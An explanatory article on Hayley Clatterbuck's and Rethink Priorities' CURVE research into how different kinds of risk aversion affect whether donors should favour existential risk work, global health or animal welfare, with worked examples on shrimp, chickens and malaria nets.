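# Hayley Clatterbuck on risk aversion and the case for existential risk work

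## Expected value, existential risk and three kinds of risk aversion

Hayley Clatterbuck is an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and a senior research manager at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies where charitable money does the most good. Part of her work there concerns a popular argument in philanthropy that the best use of a donor's money is reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value). She asks how risk aversion affects that argument, and her answer depends on the kind of risk aversion. Extra concern about the worst states the world could end up in strengthens the case for existential risk work, while a dislike of achieving nothing or of acting on poorly known probabilities can weaken it. Clatterbuck works out what follows from each attitude without advocating any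 of them.

The work began with the CURVE sequence ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"), ten posts that her team started publishing in October 2023. In the introduction, written for Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer and Clatterbuck named two claims to test: that donors should choose whatever maximizes expected value, and that this policy favours existential risk work over all else. They did not recommend a particular split of money between global health, animals and existential risk.

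Clatterbuck was only one of several people who wrote the sequence. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, she compared helping humans, chickens and shrimp, but left out existential risk projects. Her colleague Laura Duffy included them in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a Rethink Priorities report that uses, among other tools, a decision rule Duffy and Clatterbuck built together. The following year, in the conference talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) drew lessons from the whole set of reports.

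### Expected value and fanaticism

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Duffy opens with a choice between two buttons. Button A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, and button B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. A saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives in expectation and B saves 0.01 × 1,200 = 12, so a person who maximizes expected value presses B, despite the 99% chance that it will save nobody.

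The same calculation makes small reductions in existential risk look overwhelmingly valuable. If a project lowers the probability of a catastrophe, its expected value is the size of that reduction multiplied by the difference in value between a world that escapes the catastrophe and one that suffers it, which is enormous. About 8 billion people are alive, so a project that lowers the chance of everyone's death by one basis point (a hundredth of one percent) saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Counting a trillion future people as well raises the figure to over 100 million. A malaria charity probably doesn't change the chance of extinction, and its ordinary gains are small by comparison. Clatterbuck presents this as the intuitive case for putting existential risk first.

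Halving the probability of success while doubling the payoff leaves the expected value unchanged, and this can be repeated without limit. Duffy extends her example to a one in a hundred billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion lives. The expected value is still 12 lives, which is more than the near-certain rescue of ten. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for preferring a tiny chance of a vast payoff to a sure modest good, however small the chance. Fischer and Clatterbuck illustrate it with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger who claims magical powers asks for your wallet today and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. An expected value maximizer who gives the claim any probability above zero should hand over the wallet if the promised reward is large enough.

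Not everyone takes this as a refutation. There are serious arguments that maximizing expected value is the only rational policy, and the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism outright. One reader of the introduction asked how much an odd conclusion should count against a well-supported theory, given how badly people think about large numbers, and whether the alternatives were any less odd. The team replied that it was mainly exploring what the alternatives imply, and was content to motivate them without arguing for them at length. The sequence is therefore useful for guiding risk-averse donors but gives risk-neutral donors little reason to change.

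### Doubts that need no risk aversion

Even a donor who maximizes expected value has reasons to hesitate, and two of the reports supply them.

Duffy deliberately used a modest version of the case, counting only the next 120 to 180 years and assuming that humanity's numbers and quality of life stay roughly as they are now. With the payoff fixed, the result depends on whether a project has any effect, whether that effect is good, how much damage a bad effect does, and how many basis points of risk a success removes per billion dollars. In one of her cautious scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 55% chance that the effect is good. Surveyed researchers in the field typically estimated that an effective project removes between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars.

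Clatterbuck reports that projects that remove less than about 1.5 basis points per billion are roughly level with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, while projects that remove much more are 10 to 50 times better. "Roughly level" is a loose standard, since Duffy treats two causes as competitive whenever neither is ten times as good as the other. For the less effective projects, the margin is small enough that ordinary disagreement about a project's effectiveness could erase it, though her count does not put nets ahead.

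An obvious reply is that the count leaves out the long future, where most of the value was supposed to lie. Arvo Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, dealt with that part. In his model the world ends in year t with probability r(t). If it survives, it adds an amount of value v(t) and moves on to the next year. The expected value of the future is then the sum, over all years, of

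(1 − r(1)) × (1 − r(2)) × … × (1 − r(t)) × v(t).

If the risk is a constant 1% a year and each year is worth one unit, the expected total is 99 units. At 0.1% it is 999. High background risk therefore lowers the value of escaping any one danger, because other dangers remain. Toby Ord and David Thorstad made this point earlier with a simpler model.

Muñoz Morán estimated the value of cutting the yearly risk of extinction by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years, under twenty combinations of assumptions about risk and growth in value. If risk and yearly value both stay constant, the cut is worth about 0.0005 years of the world as it now is, or a little over four hours. It is worth about 54,600 years, or 110 million times as much, if risk is high now but falls steeply once humanity gets through the present period (the "time of perils" hypothesis) and value grows with the cube of time,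 as it might if people settled space. Clatterbuck's talk describes the 110 million figure as a ratio between the values of two futures, but it is the ratio between the values of the same small cut in risk under two sets of assumptions.

Neither assumption produces this increase alone. By Muñoz Morán's figures, switching only to the time of perils multiplies the value by about 18, and switching only to cubic growth multiplies it by about 680. Both are needed because cubic growth adds most of its value late, and people have to survive until then for that value to be realized.

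This may trouble someone who maximizes expected value less than it first appears. Even with a credence of just 1%, the most optimistic combination contributes 546 years to the average, about a million times what the constant case offers. That combination therefore determines a strict maximizer's choice, and the expected value remains astronomical. But it now depends on a modest credence in a speculative future, multiplied by a small chance of affecting it. Fischer and Clatterbuck suspect that a bet on existential risk made for this reason may itself be fanatical.

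### Three attitudes to risk

People who balk at such bets may be balking at different things.

**Avoid-the-worst risk aversion** gives extra weight to the worst states the world could end up in. Clatterbuck's everyday test for it is how early you get to the airport. A traveller who arrives hours ahead gives up a little time on every trip to rule out missing a flight.

Someone with **difference-making risk aversion** gives extra weight to the chance that their action achieves nothing or does harm, compared with doing nothing. They press Duffy's button A, because button B will almost certainly save no one.

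**Ambiguity aversion** is reluctance to act on poorly known probabilities. Clatterbuck imagines Matt, who has watched a coin land heads about half the time in 1,000 flips, and Pat, who knows nothing about the coin. Both put the chance of heads at 50%. They can take a sure dollar or a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails, for an expected value of $2.50. If both are ambiguity-averse, Matt will still take the bet, but Pat may prefer the dollar.

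The first two kinds of risk aversion are both ways of disliking a bad result, but they differ in what counts as the result. If a donor pays for pandemic defences and no pandemic comes, someone who wants to avoid the worst will be satisfied with the state of the world, while someone who wants to make a difference will be disappointed that the money changed nothing. Clatterbuck says that, broadly, the first person will favour existential risk work more than she would on expected value alone, while the second will lean toward global health, where a donation very probably helps somebody. Ambiguity aversion also favours global health, because research has established the probabilities there much more precisely.

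Ambiguity aversion is the hardest of the three to turn into a rule. One method calculates the expected value under every probability the evidence allows and gives extra weight to the lowest result. Pat's results range from losing $5 to winning $10, so she refuses the bet if she gives the lowest enough weight. Another method adjusts an uncertain estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing the evidence. A reader of the forum version suggested that this second method is just expected value maximization with better numbers, and Clatterbuck agreed that it affects what one believes but not the rule for choosing. A donor could also refuse bets whose odds nobody knows, on the ground that taking them is irrational in itself.

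### A formula for avoiding the worst

For avoid-the-worst risk aversion Clatterbuck borrows a rule from Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton: risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. List an action's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and write u(x) for the value of an outcome. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

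The formula starts with the value of the worst outcome, since you are certain to do at least that well. It then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better one. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r shrinks probabilities, and small ones proportionally more, better outcomes get less weight. The usual example is r(p) = p².

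Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of a day at the beach worth 2 if the weather is cold (probability 0.2), 3 if it is warm (0.4) and 6 if it is hot (0.4). The expected value is 4. With the squared weighting, the value is 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

Clatterbuck's example is a coin bet that wins $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = $50, so an expected value maximizer accepts. REU starts with the worst outcome, −$100, and adds the $300 improvement from getting heads, weighted by the square of its probability. The square of 0.5 is 0.25, so the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25. Refusing is worth zero, so the risk-averse person refuses. The prize for heads would have to be more than $300 for her to accept.

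Commenters on the sequence objected that economics textbooks derive risk aversion from the diminishing value of money. A second hundred dollars matters less than the first, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. On that view, risk aversion means little when the stakes are not money. Clatterbuck responds by stipulating that every dollar in her bet is worth the same, and she invites readers to substitute any good for which that is true. She concedes that the stipulation is unrealistic for money and that money's diminishing value may partly explain our reactions to such bets, so the coin bet illustrates how the rule works but is poor evidence that anyone follows it.

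Better evidence comes from a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No way of valuing money produces both choices under expected utility, however steeply the value of extra money diminishes. REU allows both, which is why Buchak insists that the two explanations of risk aversion differ in substance. The difference matters for charity, because a donor may well think that the thousandth life saved counts as much as the first and still care more about what happens if things go badly.

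Another reader asked why REU should adjust the probabilities when people care about the outcomes. Clatterbuck replied that a rival rule, weighted linear utility, adjusts for the values of the outcomes instead, and that she chose REU partly because it is better established.

REU does not favour every attempt to prevent something terrible. To illustrate the wish to prevent such outcomes, Duffy cuts button B's payoff to 900 lives. This lowers its expected value to 9, below A's 9.9, yet someone especially anxious not to let 900 people die might still press it. Whether REU also favours B depends on what would happen to the 900 otherwise. If they are already doomed and B offers a 1% chance of rescuing them, REU squares that chance to 0.01% and scores B at 0.09, against 9.8 for A. Suppose instead that the 900 face a 1% risk of all dying, that B removes this risk, and that the alternative rescues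 ten other people for certain. Rescuing the ten leaves 910 alive with probability 0.99 and only ten alive otherwise, an expected 901. Removing the risk leaves exactly 900 alive. Expected value narrowly favours rescuing the ten, but REU scores that option at 10 + 0.9801 × 900 = 892, below the 900 for removing the risk.

Existential risk work resembles the second story as long as catastrophe is less likely than survival. If those are the only two outcomes, the squared weighting multiplies the expected value of a small cut in the probability of catastrophe, p, by 2 × (1 − p). This multiplier is 1.6 when p is 20% and falls below 1 when p exceeds 50%. It also applies to the harm from a project that backfires and makes catastrophe slightly more likely.

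## October 2023: helping humans, chickens or shrimp

Clatterbuck's own post leaves out existential risk projects, but it examines a similar choice. A donor can try to help an enormous number of individuals, though there is only a small probability that things are going terribly for them, or choose a more modest but dependable good. Clatterbuck uses this choice to show how much a donor's attitude to risk can change the answer, and she doesn't defend any one attitude.

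### Why the smallest animals win on expected value

Farming kills an estimated 300 million cows, 70 billion chickens, 300 to 620 billion shrimp and more than a trillion insects a year. The more numerous the animal, the weaker the evidence tends to be that it is sentient (able to feel pleasure or pain). But the numbers grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so a donor who multiplies the two will usually favour the smallest animals. The philosopher Jeff Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion", a pun on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) write in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that there are about 10 billion billion insects, so if each has even a millionth of a person's capacity for good and bad experiences, their interests together outweigh humanity's more than a thousand times over.

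Clatterbuck works with invented numbers. One project helps 100 million farmed shrimp, raising the value of each life from −0.01 to 0. Another costs about the same and helps 1,000 people, raising the value of each life from 10 to 50. The people are certainly sentient, the shrimp have a 0.1 chance of being sentient, and both projects are sure to work.

If shrimp are sentient, doing nothing leaves −1,000,000 units of shrimp welfare and 10,000 of human welfare. If they aren't, only the 10,000 counts. The expected value of doing nothing is therefore 0.1 × (−990,000) + 0.9 × 10,000 = −90,000. Helping people raises this to −50,000, and helping shrimp raises it to 10,000. Helping shrimp has a higher expected value than helping people at any chance of sentience above 0.04.

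Some moral theories do not lead to this result. A Kantian who values rationality will think shrimp have little of it, and Martha Nussbaum holds that a gain to one species cannot make up for a loss to another. Clatterbuck is writing for people who add up welfare across individuals but are still reluctant to accept the conclusion.

### Should human welfare count for more?

The obvious way to avoid ranking shrimp above people is to give human welfare extra weight, a view Clatterbuck calls hierarchicalism. If a unit of human welfare counts ten times as much as a unit of shrimp welfare, helping people scores 400,000 and helping shrimp scores 100,000. Any weight above 2.5 puts people first.

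She rejects this weighting for two reasons. First, nothing determines whether the weight should be two, ten or a hundred, so people can pick whichever number supports the conclusion they already held. Second, if value lies in how experiences feel, two identical pains should matter equally whoever has them. Many people would give a dog's pain more weight than a pig's, and she sees no reason for that except bias.

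A reader on the forum thought she had reached her conclusion too quickly. The reader suggested that the same bliss might do less for a shrimp's well-being than for a person's, or that the well-being of different creatures might count differently even if only experiences make a life go well. Clatterbuck conceded that the post had attacked "a fairly naive hierarchicalism". She took the first suggestion seriously, since human suffering can lead to despair when people reflect on it and to fresh pain when they remember it. But human suffering would then matter more because of those further effects, and the suffering of an animal with the same capacities would matter just as much. She left the second suggestion open.

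Clatterbuck's alternative is to count all welfare equally and change the attitude to risk. The charge of arbitrariness applies here too, because somebody has to choose how risk-averse to be. She raises this objection in a footnote and sets it aside. But a risk attitude has at least one constraint that species weights lack, because a donor who adopts one to avoid helping shrimp ought to apply it to her other choices as well.

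### The reversal

REU, Buchak's rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, strengthens the case for helping shrimp. Helping people scores −950,000 + 0.81 × 1,000,000 = −140,000. Helping shrimp still scores 10,000, because the total is then the same whether or not shrimp can feel anything. The gap between the two projects grows from 60,000 to 150,000, and they tie when the chance that shrimp are sentient is about 2%, down from 4%.

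Difference-making risk aversion supports the opposite conclusion. Clatterbuck imagines Jane, a major philanthropist who moves millions of dollars from fighting child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms. Jane thinks there is only a 1% chance that the insects are sentient, so although her decision maximizes expected value, it almost certainly achieves nothing.

To capture what is troubling about this, Clatterbuck adapts REU. For each possible state of the world, she subtracts the value that would have existed anyway from the value that results from acting. She ranks these differences from worst to best and applies the same formula to them. This is difference-making REU, or DMREU, which her post labels DMRAEV. Helping shrimp makes a difference of 1,000,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise none, so it scores 0.1² × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Helping people is certain to make a difference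 of 40,000, so it scores 40,000.

| Action | Total if shrimp are sentient (0.1) | Total if they are not (0.9) | Expected value | REU | Expected difference | DMREU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990,000 | 10,000 | −90,000 | −180,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Help shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Help humans | −950,000 | 50,000 | −50,000 | −140,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

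A donor who dislikes futility therefore acts much like a hierarchicalist, but for a different reason. If new evidence showed that shrimp were probably sentient, she would change her mind, while a hierarchicalist might accept the evidence and still discount shrimp.

Either kind of risk aversion could be called caution. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find the same ambiguity in precautionary principles for animals, because one can be cautious about harming creatures that may be sentient or about burdening humans needlessly. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes such principles in his book *The Edge of Sentience*. In a commentary on the book, Tomasz Żuradzki asks for a clearer distinction among the competing forms of risk aversion, because they support different policies.

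### How much the reversal depends on the inputs

Helping people scores higher than helping shrimp on DMREU only if the probability that shrimp are sentient is below 0.2. Rethink Priorities' own rough estimate of that probability has a mean of 0.426, with a 90% interval from 0.2 to 0.7. At 0.426, helping shrimp scores 0.426² × 1,000,000, or about 181,000, more than four times the score for helping people. Clatterbuck acknowledges in a footnote that a donor averse to futility might therefore still choose to help shrimp.

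She chose a low figure, 0.1, to favour humans. That makes sense when the aim is to show that helping shrimp still has the higher expected value. But it also makes the reversal easier to get, so the claim that difference-making favours people over shrimp is less secure than she suggests in her summary. The claim fits animals with lower estimates better.

The 0.426 figure is shaky because it depends on the assumption that shrimp are as likely to be sentient as crabs. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that Birch counts caridean shrimps among the serious candidates for sentience, but not penaeid shrimps, which include the main farmed species. He classes penaeid shrimps as a priority for investigation, which may only mean that scientists haven't studied them enough.

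Squaring the probability is also only one convenient example of risk aversion. At a 0.1 chance of sentience, any exponent above about 1.4 ranks helping people first. At a 0.426 chance, the exponent would have to be about 3.8 for the same result, and a donor that averse to futility would treat a 50% chance of success as if it were about 7%.

The ranking also depends on how much each shrimp stands to gain, which the model sets at 0.01. With the chance of sentience at 0.1, helping people wins on expected value as well if the gain per shrimp is below 0.004, and helping shrimp wins even on DMREU if it is above 0.04. A forum reader pointed out that the results depend on how intensely an animal can feel as well as on whether it feels at all. Clatterbuck agreed, and noted that the model assigns each shrimp a much smaller benefit than each person.

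Buhler (2026), in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, thinks this is the real crux. Someone could be certain that shrimp feel pain and still believe they feel it too faintly for their numbers to compensate. Derek Shiller, who has worked on Rethink Priorities' models, replied that nobody has a good theory of how neurons give rise to welfare, so nobody should be confident that animals with small brains have only faint feelings. In his view, a small brain is better evidence that an animal feels nothing than that it feels faintly. If he is right, a model that puts most of the uncertainty into the probability of sentience is a reasonable simplification, though the size of the benefit would still need an argument.

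Clatterbuck also assumes that both projects are certain to work. Grilo (2026) argues in *Are you overestimating the importance of the probability of sentience?* that other features of a donation may matter more to its chance of helping, such as whether it pays for incremental work or a long shot. If both projects had the same all-or-nothing chance of working, their DMREU scores would shrink by the same proportion and the human project would still score higher. But if the human project had a 50% chance of working and the shrimp project were still certain to work, the two would tie at 10,000.

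### Chickens

Humans and shrimp are extreme cases because humans are certainly sentient and shrimp are enormously numerous. Clatterbuck points out that the highest expected values should come from helping animals that are both likely to be sentient and numerous, and factory farming has created huge populations of them. She adds a project that raises 1 million chickens from −1 to 1, with a 0.9 chance that chickens are sentient. She assumes that if shrimp are sentient then chickens are too, so there is a 0.1 chance that all three are sentient, a 0.8 chance that only humans and chickens are, and a 0.1 chance that only humans are.

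Two of the figures in her post don't follow from its formulas. Doing nothing should score −1,990,000 + 0.81 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −1,170,000 on REU, but the post gives −1,279,900. The corrected score can be checked against the score for helping people, which must be exactly 40,000 higher because helping people adds 40,000 in every state of the world. The DMREU of helping chickens should be 0.9² × 2,000,000 = 1,620,000, twice the 810,000 in the post. The table below uses the corrected figures, which don't change the rankings.

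| Action | Expected value | REU | Expected difference | DMREU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990,000 | −1,170,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Help shrimp | −890,000 | −980,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Help chickens | 810,000 | 650,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Help humans | −950,000 | −1,130,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Helping chickens comes out well ahead on every rule. Helping people would overtake it on DMREU only if the chance of chicken sentience fell below about 14%. Clatterbuck recognizes that this will disappoint anyone who turned to difference-making in order to put people first. Even without risk aversion, the case for chickens gives a strict maximizer of expected value a reason not to go as far as helping the very smallest animals.

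### Spreading the money across species

A donor who dislikes futility can also make several unlikely bets at once. Clatterbuck's example is Shane, who won't fund shrimp welfare alone because he gives it a 0.1 chance of mattering. He might still divide his money among shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms, reasoning that five such chances add up to 0.5. A hierarchicalist would see no advantage in combining them.

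Shane's arithmetic is slightly off. If the five chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the species is sentient is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Spreading the budget still helps him a good deal. Suppose each species gets a fifth of it and, if sentient, would gain a fifth of the 1,000,000 units that the shrimp project offers. The expected difference stays at 100,000, but the DMREU rises from 10,000 to about 34,900, close to the 40,000 for helping people. With seven species it would be about 42,200, so helping the small animals would again score higher than helping people.

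All of this depends on whether the chances of sentience in different invertebrates are independent. They may be largely independent if sentience evolved separately in different lineages. But if sentience is hard to evolve and tends to persist once it appears, then probably either all of these invertebrates are sentient or none are, and the combined chance falls back toward 0.1. William McAuliffe, in Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare*, suggests that pairing insects with fish is more promising. Some researchers think the earliest vertebrates already had experiences at a time when invertebrates did not. If so, whether insects later became sentient is at least partly a separate question.

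### Poorly known probabilities

The chance that shrimp are sentient is low and also hard to estimate. Clatterbuck told one reader that she would consider probabilities from 0.75 to 1 for chickens and from 0.05 to 0.75 for shrimp, and that she was even less certain about AI systems. Expected value does not reflect the width of these ranges, just as it is the same for Matt and Pat even though only Matt has any evidence about the coin.

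She draws on Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, for the case against treating them alike. When people know little about a project, they have to leave some probability for spectacular success, which raises the project's expected value even though nobody has evidence that such success is a real possibility. A funder who ranks projects by expected value therefore rewards ignorance and gives applicants a reason not to collect evidence that might narrow the range of outcomes. Averaging over that range also produces a precise-looking number, which makes it easy to forget how little anyone knew.

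Clatterbuck adds her own example, based on some philosophers' view that all matter is slightly conscious. There are so many rocks that, if we give this view even a tiny probability, maximizing expected value may mean prioritizing rock welfare. She suggests that people who reject this conclusion because the evidence about shrimp is so much better than the evidence about rocks are already somewhat averse to ambiguity.

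Clatterbuck thinks a donor could reasonably either support humans and other animals whose sentience is better established or pay for research into which animals are sentient. She suspects this research would be very valuable because so many animals are at stake. Donors can adjust their estimate for a new malaria programme toward the average result of earlier ones. This is harder for shrimp projects, because how well earlier ones did depends on whether shrimp are sentient, which nobody knows. When a reader asked how much of the uncertainty came from a lack of studies, Clatterbuck answered that it might be quite a bit, though invertebrates may also be harder to study because their behaviour and nervous systems are so unlike ours.

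Other attitudes to risk give donors less reason to fund research. McAuliffe argues that a donor determined to avoid the worst outcomes has little reason to fund it, since no study is likely to change her decisions by ruling out sentience in the most abundant animals. A donor averse to futility will worry that any single study will probably make no difference, though she may be willing to fund a whole body of work.

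Clatterbuck gives no formal model of ambiguity aversion, but McAuliffe works through the method that gives extra weight to the lowest expected value. In his example, farmers kill 100 insects with a painful pesticide, and the probability that the insects' lives are neutral rather than miserable is between 0.7 and 0.9. A humane pesticide would halve the pain of dying. Giving up pesticide would end that pain but double the population. At a probability of 0.8, both options have an expected value of −2,000. If the lowest expected value gets three quarters of the weight and the highest gets the rest, the humane pesticide scores −2,250 and giving up pesticide scores −2,500, because its expected value depends more on the unknown probability when there are more insects.

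The same method, applied to Clatterbuck's shrimp, favours helping the shrimp. Helping them leaves an expected total of 10,000 whatever their chance of sentience. Helping people leaves 50,000 minus 1,000,000 times that chance, which is zero at her lowest figure of 0.05 and −700,000 at her highest of 0.75. Comparing only the difference each project makes also favours the shrimp, since even at 0.05 the expected gain is 50,000 from helping shrimp and 40,000 from helping people. For ambiguity aversion to favour people here, the donor must take probabilities of sentience below 4% seriously, refuse poorly grounded bets outright, or dislike futility as well. Clatterbuck and Fischer returned to the subject in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (*Ethics*, 2024), which Buhler cites for an argument that aversion to risk or ambiguity may decisively undermine the case for small animals.

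Ambiguity is less of a problem for the chicken project. Clatterbuck doubted that the uncertainty about chickens was enough to favor helping people instead, and her numbers support her doubt. At 0.75, the bottom of her range, the chicken project still has an expected gain of 1,500,000.

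## Late 2023: existential risk projects against malaria nets and hen welfare

Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities adds existential risk projects to the comparison. It replaces the invented numbers of Clatterbuck's species model with estimates of what projects achieve, though some of the estimates are guesses. Duffy measures every benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000, and converts animal suffering into its human equivalent. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost.

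### The projects

The Against Malaria Foundation is the dependable option, averting about 19 DALYs per $1,000. For hens, Duffy considers campaigns that press companies to stop using eggs from caged birds. She puts the chance that hens are sentient at 75% to 95%. If they are, she puts their welfare range (how intense their best and worst experiences can be, relative to a human's) between 0.02 and 1, with a mean of 0.29. On these figures, the campaigns avert more than 1,100 DALYs per $1,000, about 60 times as many as malaria nets.

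She also considers a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms, which averts about 1,500 DALYs per $1,000. Stunning shrimp before slaughter averts only 38, because slaughter takes up so little of a shrimp's life. A campaign for road safety laws, with roughly a 24% chance of success, has almost the same expected value as malaria nets, but a low to moderate dislike of achieving nothing cuts its relative value by at least half. Attitudes to risk can therefore affect comparisons within global health as well as between causes.

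Duffy considers two general types of existential risk project. Compared with the "conservative" type, the "risky" type is less likely to have any effect, and any effect it has is less certain to be good, but its expected effect is larger. She models each type with two spans of impact, 100 to 1,000 years ("near-term") and 10,000 to 100,000 years ("long-term").

The span measures different things in different models. If a project gets credit only for averting a catastrophe, the span ends when some other event would have undone the benefit. If it gets credit for lowering the risk, the span is how long the reduction lasts. Even the longer span leaves out most of the future that the astronomical estimates rely on.

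### Four ways to count success

Duffy and Clatterbuck's joint rule, DMREU, scores a project by the difference it makes. In Duffy's model, an existential risk project makes a positive difference only if it prevents a catastrophe, and it does enormous harm if it causes one.

An invented example, not one of Duffy's, shows why the chance of backfiring matters so much. Suppose a project has a 0.001% chance of averting a catastrophe and gaining V, the value at stake, and a 0.0005% chance of causing one and losing V. Otherwise it changes nothing. Its expected value is 0.00001V − 0.000005V = 0.000005V, which is positive and could be huge. With squared probabilities, its DMREU is

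−V + 0.999995² × V + 0.00001² × V ≈ −0.00001V.

Squaring roughly doubles the weight on the chance of harm and shrinks the weight on success to one in ten billion. To break even with the same risk of harm, the project would need about a 0.32% chance of success, more than 600 times the chance of harm. Raising V only makes the score more negative, because the whole score is a multiple of V.

Weighted linear utility (WLU), a rule from the philosophers Bottomley and Williamson, weights each outcome by how bad it is and not by its rank. If an outcome x has probability p and weight w(x), then

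WLU = sum of p × w(x) × x, divided by the sum of p × w(x).

WLU gives worse outcomes larger weights, so the size of the stakes matters. A bet might have a 60% chance of saving some number of lives and a 40% chance of losing the same number. With one life at stake, the weights might be 0.99 for the gain and 1.01 for the loss, and the bet scores about 0.19. With a million lives at stake, the weights might be 0.5 and 1.5, and the score falls to about −333,000. DMREU with squared probabilities gives both bets a negative score. Duffy applies WLU, like DMREU, to the difference a project makes, so here too an existential risk project succeeds only if it averts a catastrophe.

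Under her third model, expected difference made (EDM), lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as an achievement in itself. A donor who knew that her project cut the risk by one in 100,000 would credit it with V/100,000, just as she would under expected value. But donors don't know how large the effect is, or even whether it is good. Duffy therefore calculates the expected difference under many possible values of the inputs and gives extra weight to the worst results.

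Another invented example shows how this separates the two types of project. Project A has an 11% chance of lowering the risk by one unit and a 9% chance of raising it by half a unit. Project B has the same chance of raising it by half a unit but an 81% chance of lowering it by one. On average, A removes 0.065 units and B removes 0.765. The worst tenth of cases averages −0.45 for both. If the donor weights this figure and the overall average equally, A scores about −0.19 and B about 0.16.

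REU, the rule for avoiding the worst, applies to whole states of the world. Duffy's model has eight, depending on whether hens are suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future. The REU results vary widely with the background level of risk and with how well a project works, so she also calculates a version that gives extra weight to the lowest results. This version adds ambiguity aversion to the wish to avoid the worst.

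### The results

Duffy scores each project by powers of ten. A score of 3 means 1,000 units of value per $1,000, and −3 means a loss of 1,000 units. The figures below come from her revision of 6 November 2023, as the first version of her table used whole numbers. The DMREU, WLU and both REU columns use moderate risk aversion, and the second REU column adds the higher level of ambiguity aversion.

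| Project | Expected value | REU | REU plus ambiguity aversion | EDM, lower ambiguity aversion | EDM, higher ambiguity aversion | DMREU | WLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky | 5.0 | 4.3 | −4.2 | 3.7 | −5.1 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Long-term conservative | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| Near-term risky | 3.2 | 2.3 | −2.2 | 1.7 | −3.1 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Near-term conservative | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
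| Hen campaigns | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

On expected value, the long-term risky project is about 80 times as good as hen campaigns and 5,000 times as good as nets, but on DMREU it is far worse than doing nothing. Moving from the near-term to the long-term version multiplies the project's expected value by about 60 and its loss on DMREU by about 100.

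The long-term conservative project also does badly under DMREU and WLU, but it still does well under EDM. Even with the higher level of ambiguity aversion, it is about 40 times as good as hen campaigns. The values of nets and hen campaigns barely change in any column, although the value of hen campaigns turned negative at the highest level of WLU risk aversion that Duffy tested, because they have a small chance of doing great harm.

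In the table above, the long-term risky project's lead over hen campaigns falls from about 80 times on expected value to about 16 times on REU, and its lead over nets falls from 5,000 times to 1,000. The scores in Duffy's follow-up report fall in the same way, though she writes there that a wish to avoid the worst makes existential risk projects more cost-effective relative to other causes. REU on its own should raise the value of a small cut in the risk of an unlikely catastrophe, so the drop probably comes from some other difference between her models. Her figures show that a donor who wants to avoid the worst can still put long-term existential risk projects first, but they don't show that such a donor has stronger reasons to do so than an expected value maximizer.

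### How little risk aversion it takes

Duffy describes each level of DMREU risk aversion by a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a gamble that might save 1,000. An expected value maximizer takes the gamble if the chance of success is above 1%. The moderate level in the table describes someone who requires at least a 5% chance. Duffy chose this level partly by intuition and partly from a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents required more than 5%.

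At a threshold of just 3%, DMREU is negative for all four existential risk projects. If the weighting is a power of the probability, as in the squared examples, this seemingly mild caution has a much larger effect on smaller chances. A 3% threshold means an exponent of about 1.3 (squaring matches a threshold of 10%), so a 3% chance counts as 1%, a third of its real size, while a 0.001% chance counts for only about a thirty-seventh of its real size. A project with a 0.001% chance of success has a positive score only if its chance of causing an equally large catastrophe is less than about a fiftieth of that. We probably can't infer from someone's answer to a question about a 3% chance how she should treat chances thousands of times smaller.

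Duffy's follow-up examines the chance of backfiring more directly, using twelve hypothetical $100 million projects and counting only the next few generations. At the same 3% threshold, all the projects with a 45% chance of raising the risk if they have any effect score below zero, while some of those with a 10% chance still score above it.

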